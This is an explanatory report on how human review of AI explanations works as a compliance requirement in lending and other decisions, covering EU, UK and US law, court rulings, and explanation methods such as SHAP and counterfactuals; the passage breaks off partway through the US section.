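# Human review of AI explanations as a compliance requirement: how it works, where it fails and how it could be reformed

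## What does it mean to comply by having a person review an AI's explanation?

Many laws and supervisory rules let an organisation use an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if a person can learn why the system produced a given output and can correct that output. The explanation is the account of why the system produced the output, and the reviewer is the person with the duty to examine that account and the power to change the outcome. Such rules apply in lending, insurance, hiring and welfare. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of systems that assess creditworthiness, though *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that EU legislators have postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027.

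### A loan refusal from start to finish

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model uses her application and credit file to estimate the probability that she will default. If the probability exceeds the bank's cut-off, the system marks the application for refusal.

The bank now has a score but no reason for it. Many credit models combine their inputs in such complex ways that nobody can read the reason off the model, so a separate program computes one afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes one such procedure, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The program compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. It groups related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise, such as credit history, and divides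 the difference between the two applicants' scores among these factors. To calculate one factor's share, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, records how much the score changes when that factor switches, and averages this change over every possible order of switching. The bank then gives the factors with the largest shares as its reasons.

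In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means that default is more likely. The applicant's missed payments add 3 to her score and her recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Her short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. If the program switches the credit history before the credit use, the score doesn't change at that step; if it switches the history second, the score rises by 4. The credit history is therefore assigned the average, 2, and credit use gets 2 by the same reasoning. The four shares (3, 2.5, 2 and 2) add up to the gap of 9.5, and a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries.

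In Shanklin and colleagues' account, the model and its cut-off decide alone. A bank that must add human review then sends the case to a loan officer, who sees the score, the stated reasons and the file. She might check whether the missed payments belong to this applicant, or ask for a document. Then she confirms the refusal or changes it.

The bank keeps a record of the data, the score, the explanation, the officer's decision and her reasons for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls for overseers to write down their rationale so that others can audit it. Months later, an internal auditor or an examiner from the bank's supervisor samples the bank's records and checks whether the reasons fit the data and whether the officer followed procedure. The explanation of one customer's score can therefore become audit evidence. Lenders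 likewise need consistent reasons both for refusal letters and for internal and external audits, according to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025).

If the bank bought the model, two organisations share this chain. The firm that built the model is the provider and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

### Who reads the explanation, and why

The loan officer reads the explanation to decide whether this one output is right. She may do this at different points in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a reviewer who works as a "gate" from one who works as a "switch". If the officer is a gate, no refusal takes effect until she signs it. If she is a switch, refusals go out by default, but she can stop or alter one. She may also see the case only after the refusal has taken effect, because the customer complained or because the bank reviews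 past cases in batches. A signature doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the case. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is a gate but not an overseer. Lawyers call review that can actually change the result "meaningful human involvement", as opposed to token approval.

Validators, auditors and supervisors read explanations to decide whether the bank may use the model at all. Their work is part of model risk management, the rules by which banks and insurers document, independently test and monitor their models. A validator mainly wants to know which factors drive scores across all applicants, rather than for one applicant, and whether that pattern makes economic sense. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems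 across many outputs and may lead to retraining the model. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

The applicant herself reads the explanation to decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says deployers owe her an explanation clear enough to let her understand, review and challenge the decision. Her challenge may bring in a human reviewer, who reads the explanation alongside her objection.

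An explanation that suits one of these readers can fail another, as Shanklin and colleagues show with their loan figures. Suppose the credit file overstates how much of her existing credit an applicant uses. Correcting that entry would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the two factors on the notice. But the notice gives her no reason to check the entry, because the program split the joint effect in half. A validator might be content with the notice because it divides the score gap acceptably, but it steers an applicant who is looking for a mistake away from this one.

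### Kinds of explanation

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a person can get an answer to the question "why did the model produce this output?" It defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but a model whose inner workings nobody can understand may still be explainable through its behaviour. The US standards agency NIST uses the two words almost the other way round, so readers have to check which sense a given rule uses. Both properties are also matters of degree, so a supervisor will often conclude that a model has them "to a certain extent".

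A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the decision to refuse this woman. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the cases it handles. Customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators rely on global ones.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Examples include a small decision tree, which a reader can trace through a series of if-then questions, and a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. A person can follow a model without finding its logic sensible. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) treat these as distinct problems. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow it, and nonintuitive if the relationships it relies on make no sense to the person looking at them.

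Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the same averaging idea as the Wells Fargo procedure. The size of each SHAP value shows how strongly the input influenced the prediction, and its sign shows whether the input pushed towards refusal or approval. LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simpler model to the results to see which inputs mattered most for applications similar to this one. An insurer might use such an attribution to tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on their premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%.

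A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a typical one, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Counterfactuals and attributions can highlight different factors. Suppose the score of the woman in the example is 3.5 points above the cut-off. Lighter use of her existing credit would by itself take off 4 points and win approval, but a clean payment record would take off only 3 and she would still be refused. A counterfactual would therefore involve credit use or the short credit history, the two factors that ranked last in the attribution.

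A model-written rationale is a language model's own statement of the reasons for its output, for example when a bank asks it to assess a loan file and justify the assessment. Such a rationale reads like a colleague's memo, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that it need not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A language model can also write up an explanation produced by another method. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives a model a person's data, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and prompts it to write a narrative for that person. The resulting text is a feature attribution in prose, and it depends on both the attribution method and the language model that writes it.

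### What the arrangement takes for granted

A regulator who accepts the bank's process as adequate is making at least five assumptions.

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the model's output. If the model relied on a protected characteristic and the explanation named income, the officer would examine the wrong thing and the bank could hide an unlawful reason behind an innocent one.

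2. The explanation contains what a person needs in order to spot an error. Faithfulness alone does not secure this, as the overstated credit use shows. The officer may need facts that no explanation of the model supplies, such as a sign that the applicant differs from the people in the training data, or an outside benchmark to hold the score against.

3. The reviewer can use the explanation, and does. Gaube and colleagues break this into noticing the relevant cue and interpreting it correctly, which call for different kinds of help: a clear screen for noticing, and training and feedback on past decisions for interpreting. The reviewer also has to want to find mistakes. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight.

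4. The reviewer has the time and authority to act. A loan officer needs permission in the software to reverse a refusal, minutes enough to look into it, and confidence that her employer will not punish her for doing so.

5. Someone checks that the review works. A bank would have to know its reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they correct, and also their false override rate, the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. Neither figure appears in a record which shows only that an officer signed.

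### Why lawmakers chose it

The European rule is older than modern machine learning. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces it to France's data protection law of 1978 and from there to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. When the European Commission proposed an early version in 1990, it argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so when an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. Although the rule relied on human involvement, the Commission also feared that decision-makers would give a computer's output too much weight because it looked objective, and would abdicate their own responsibility. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for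 evidence against it.

Bygrave reads a concern for human dignity into these comments. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish a strong and a weak form of the dignity argument. In the strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect for the person simply by being human. In the weak form, which they find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to circumstances that the data left out or giving the person a chance to object. The quality of the review is important only in the weak form, since a reviewer who never overturns a decision could still satisfy the strong form.

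Lawmakers paired human review with an explanation so that people could contest decisions. The 1995 Directive gave people a right to know the logic of such automated decisions, and Bygrave infers that organisations must understand that logic and keep it documented. In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit dates from amendments of 1976. Legislators expected this duty to make lenders discriminate less and to help applicants learn where they fell short and correct errors.

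Accountability is another reason for human review. If a model refuses the loan and no person has approved the refusal, nobody may be answerable for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that closing this gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the decision. They add that a person can bear responsibility only for what she is in a position to know about, so she needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.

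Another reason for human review is the hope that people will catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Accusations that a human had helped review were wrong much less often, but still 44% of the time. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. Crootof and colleagues also list motives that have little to do with accuracy, such as protecting jobs, slowing a system down, or merely showing that somebody has done something about automation.

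Financial supervisors have a further motive for requiring human review, since it lets them allow models that nobody can understand instead of forbidding them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban might deprive banks and insurers of better tools for managing risk and serving customers. They would allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, including human oversight. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors likewise suggests human oversight for highly complex systems that insurers cannot explain as well as desired. Under such a policy, regulators rely more on human reviewers in the cases where the explanations are least informative.

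## What do European and UK rules require of the reviewer and the explanation?

Two EU laws govern human review of AI output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people that no human has meaningfully considered, and gives those people a right to learn how the decision was made. The AI Act regulates the systems themselves and will require the firms that build or use high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, though those duties have not yet taken effect. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed the rule on automated decisions in February 2026.

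### Decisions that no person takes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. What counts as similarly significant is less clear, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the bank in the earlier example relied on its model and cut-off alone, its refusals would fall under Article 22.

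The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

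Human review therefore matters at two points under the GDPR. If someone reviews the case properly before the decision takes effect, the decision is not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, but the contract or consent exception permits the automated decision, the applicant can demand a review afterwards. A bank that wants to avoid relying on an exception has good reason to have a loan officer review every refusal before it takes effect, but it may also be tempted to keep the officer's role as small as the law allows.

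In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer has to consider all the relevant data and needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The organisation should also record, in its written assessment of data protection risks, how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, starts from these passages in its consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), but concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes review meaningful. The EU guidelines do not bind courts, although courts have relied on them.

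### When the score is already the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, and each firm can then say the other is responsible. The German bureau SCHUFA did this after a lender turned a woman down because of information SCHUFA had supplied. When she asked SCHUFA to explain that information, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

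The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this division. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. It considered the effect on the applicant significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Treating the score as mere preparation would also have left a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it did not make the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

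It was enough for the CJEU that bank staff's decisions nearly always followed the credit bureau's score, and it did not examine what staff did with the score before they refused a loan. A score therefore still falls under Article 22 when a loan officer signs every refusal it suggests. The Court gave no figure for how closely lenders must follow a score before they draw on it "strongly", but its reasoning makes the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, legally relevant evidence. A lender whose staff often depart from the score can argue that the score does not determine the result.

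The Dutch authority has applied a similar distinction to public bodies. A government reply to Dutch parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2025) reports the authority's advice on software that selects people for checks by the tax, benefits and customs services. These services may use such software without a specific law if, among other conditions, a selection only helps them decide whether to ask questions or gather information, and any consequences for the person follow only after an official has meaningfully handled the case. Such a selection leads to an enquiry rather than the near-certain refusal that follows a low SCHUFA score.

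The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation that takes a solely automated decision that no exception covers breaks the law even if nobody complains. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are lawful, and to let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. In mid-October 2026 Rijo still presented the original article as the law in force, and said the Commission had tried to change the interpretation of it as a prohibition.

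### How courts and regulators tell review from a rubber stamp

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and ended their contracts. Its review procedure looked demanding on paper. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, sets out Uber's defence that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, but two members of its risk team took the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. The two employees also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers*, a summary of the first-instance case of 2021.

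The first court accepted that people had taken these decisions, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

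The fourth driver's claim under Article 22 failed because Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. A protocol and two signatures had not persuaded the judges, but an interview could bring in facts the software did not have. It is still modest evidence, because a reviewer can hear a driver out and follow the software anyway. Figures for how often the risk team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged would have been stronger evidence.

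According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, the court in the linked cases held that several kinds of high-volume decisions met the test for automated decisions, including the assignment of rides, the calculation of prices and fraud probability scores, and the rating of drivers. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* records that a foundation has since brought a collective claim against Uber over the automated setting of drivers' pay and the allocation of rides. Its allegations are based on the same article.

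The March 2025 consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets out practical questions about meaningful review for the people who design it and those who carry it out. Some of these questions concern the information reviewers can consider. Reviewers need to be free to decide whether facts outside the algorithm's data matter, and the authority warns that the decision may otherwise still count as solely automated. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment, a fact that no explanation of the algorithm would have supplied.

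Reviewers also need to understand the algorithm, at least in general terms. Otherwise they would have to redo the assessment to judge the result. The paper suggests training them to answer questions such as which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, and how often the algorithm is wrong. They should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends that the screen show which factors produced a risk score, because reviewers can learn little from a bare score of 0.5, and a score in red may suggest guilt. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt results uncritically.

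Reviewers with formal authority to overrule the system may still be unwilling or unable to use it. Staff at Polish employment offices had a handbook which said that the system recorded every change they made, and they rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. The authority gives the illustration of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it. The paper also covers how much time reviewers have and whether they must clear a minimum number of cases a day, but it sets no minimum time per case.

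For evidence that review works, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject outputs (the override rate) and treat this number as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends "mystery shopping", which means introducing misleading data or outputs to check whether reviewers notice. These planted cases, or seeded errors, are more informative than the override rate because the organisation knows the right answer in advance.

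PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations considered meaningful intervention impossible, even with good procedures, if the algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. Several wanted the guidance to mention techniques that explain the outputs of such algorithms. These techniques help only if their explanations are faithful, and the 2018 guidelines take no position on faithfulness.

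The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. The guidance still includes monitoring override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. But the authority acknowledges in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that the guidance does not cover when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when an effect is "significant". The authority also stressed in its consultation paper that the paper is not a checklist, so an organisation that can answer every question well has strong evidence that it complies, but no guarantee.

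The same authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

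Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum. The decision does not settle how good a review must be, because the authority found that the blocking was fully automated and so there was no review to assess. But it indicates that a temporary suspension can be significant enough for Article 22 to apply if it cuts off someone's income. An organisation that lets software block people immediately and has staff check later may therefore be reviewing too late.

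### What the explanation must contain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, Metikoš (2023) recounts the narrow view of Wachter and colleagues that an organisation had to explain how its system worked in general, but not why it reached a particular decision.

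The CJEU rejected the narrow view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. If the Austrian court was right about this mismatch, the explanation was unfaithful.

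The expert appointed by that court thought the woman needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that the agency must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise or intelligible enough to meet this standard. A model's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would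 have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal duty, because a bank that names factors its model did not use is not describing what it applied. But the applicant can do little to check this. The Austrian court feared that a firm could supply false information unnoticed, which is why its expert had wanted the comparison scores. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It referred the woman to her separate right to see the data held about her. It also required the agency to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had shown her, a duty that helps only once someone has found such a difference.

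Because the Court is open to counterfactuals, organisations can also choose whether to give an attribution or a counterfactual. The choice can change what a person is told, since the two may point to different factors, as they did in the loan example. The judgment does not require the bank to give the applicant both.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the competent data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also held that EU law precludes rules like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave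 a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

The Amsterdam court had reached much the same position two years earlier. As Metikoš explains, it ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors that went into their decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber later incurred that sum for failing to obey the order.

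In April 2026 the Dutch authority issued a draft that tries to specify further what an explanation should contain. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the draft, which separates general explanations from explanations of individual decisions. An organisation should give the general explanation without being asked, usually before the decision, and describe the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, it should also explain the individual decision, including the personal data used, their weights in that case and any intermediate scores. The authority accepts weightings and counterfactuals but warns that they may not be enough on their own. It advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", and wants organisations to tell people when an explanation is incomplete and why.

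All of this applies to solely automated decisions. The Amsterdam court read Article 15(1)(h) as limited to them, which Metikoš criticises because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. The article is ambiguous, since it requires the information "at least" in automated cases, and the Austrian data protection authority granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. On the Dutch reading, though, a bank that adds a meaningful review does not have to explain its model's logic to the applicant. She then has a human reviewer but no explanation that she could use to challenge the reviewer or the model. She can still ask for her personal data, but the data may not show how the model used them.

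### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even if a person has reviewed the case. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 does not mention weights, counterfactuals or the procedure actually applied, so it is uncertain how much detail applicants will get.

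The European Commission's *AI Act* lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" and credit scoring that denies people a loan among high-risk systems. The Act divides oversight of these systems between provider and deployer. A bank that develops its own credit model and puts it into service is both the provider and the deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not prescribe an explanation method or set a test of whether explanations are faithful.

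Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Its fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
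- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Only the third item deals directly with explanations. All five describe what the system must enable a person to do, and none requires the person to catch errors. A provider could therefore build an excellent override function that users never use. Requiring awareness of automation bias is equally undemanding, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it.

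Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it sees a serious risk, stop using the system and inform the provider. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act lets banks and insurers meet some of these duties by following the governance rules that financial supervisors already enforce.

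Neither article requires a person to examine every output, except when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must then normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, the overseer may be a "switch" in Baum and Laux's sense, meaning that decisions take effect unless the overseer intervenes. A bank could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make decisions that the GDPR treats as solely automated, and it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to do so.

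The Act also requires little evidence of the review. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. The logs can show what the system did and when, but only those from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who checked a result. A bank that wants to prove its loan officer thought about a case will have to keep its own record of her reasons.

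These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

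Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest, including any on human oversight, were still in development, according to the European Parliament. The Commission has issued guidelines on the practices that the Act bans and on what counts as an AI system, but these do not explain how to review an output. For now, providers have to interpret Article 14 themselves. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the legislators have only postponed the problem, leaving the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems largely as they were.

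### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK has moved away from requiring special permission for solely automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, organisations may now take significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data.

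Under the statutory test in Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

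A British bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically without showing that automation is necessary for the contract and without asking for consent. The loan officer now hears complaints instead of approving refusals. The change weakens the motive for token reviews, because a bank that admits a decision is automated must now provide safeguards, whereas the admission might once have made the decision unlawful. But it also means that a person looks only at the cases that applicants contest. Applicants who don't suspect an error have little reason to contest a decision, so the information they receive about it matters more.

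The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22, sets out what meaningful involvement requires in more detail than the statute. Reviewers must play an active part, weigh the system's recommendation against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. The Amsterdam court assigned the burden of proof in much the same way. UK courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them, because both were decided after the UK left the EU.

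### The duties side by side

The table sets out the position of an applicant for credit or a job under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who reviews | What explanation, and to whom | What proof of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, solely automated decision | A person at the organisation, if the applicant asks (contract and consent cases) | The procedure and principles actually applied, to the applicant on request | No fixed form, but the organisation must be able to show that it complied |
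| GDPR, decision with meaningful review | Someone with the authority and competence to change the result | None about the model's logic on the Amsterdam court's reading; the applicant can still request her data | Evidence that the reviewer influenced decisions; a record of human involvement in the risk assessment |
| AI Act, high-risk system, from 2 December 2027 | People whom the deployer assigns and trains, though not necessarily for every case | Instructions from provider to deployer; the system's role and the decision's main elements from deployer to applicant | System logs for at least six months; no general duty to record the reviewer's reasons |
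| UK GDPR, since 5 February 2026 | A person at the organisation, if the applicant asks | Information about the decision, to the applicant | No fixed form; an organisation that claims meaningful involvement must be able to show it |

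## What do rules in the United States and Canada require?

In the United States and Canada, the duty to explain an automated decision and the duty to have a person review it often come from different laws. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal but lets software make the decision alone. California requires health insurers to leave denials to a clinician but doesn't require the clinician to see any explanation of the software's output. Federal medical law links explanation and review, because software can avoid regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations. California and Colorado have also adopted general rules on automated decisions, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. Canada has had a directive on automated decisions for its federal departments since 2019.

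### Credit refusals need reasons but no reviewer

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. The Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her, and must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A letter that says only that she missed the qualifying score, or did not meet the lender's internal standards, breaks the rule. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

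Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, even if an applicant could not see how they relate to creditworthiness. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the letter must mention it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

Traditional credit models are scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to draw reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender lists the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 28 points for her payment record and 20 for the length of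 her credit history. If applicants near the pass mark average 40 and 30, her payment record is the larger shortfall, by 12 points to 10. If all applicants average 42 and 36, her credit history is the larger one, by 16 to 14. Both methods comply, and so does any other that gives substantially similar results.

Complex models don't assign points to each factor as a scorecard does, so lenders use a post hoc explanation to assign them. The Wells Fargo procedure in the loan example follows the commentary's logic but uses a single reference applicant instead of the average. Each factor on a scorecard earns its points separately, but two inputs to a complex model may matter only in combination, and the commentary gives lenders no method for dividing a joint effect between them.

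The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that enforces these rules, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, the CFPB (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. Not understanding its own model was no defense for a lender. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. This requirement came close to a duty to show that explanations are faithful to the model.

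The CFPB (2023) then said that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample refusal letters if it did not accurately reflect why the model refused the applicant. For example, if an algorithm marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) objected in general terms to how it had used non-binding guidance. The circulars interpreted existing law rather than creating new duties, so lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, and a court could reach the bureau's old conclusions from the regulation itself. But the explicit warning about post hoc explanations is gone, so anyone who challenges a lender's explanation method now has to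 argue from the general requirement of accuracy.

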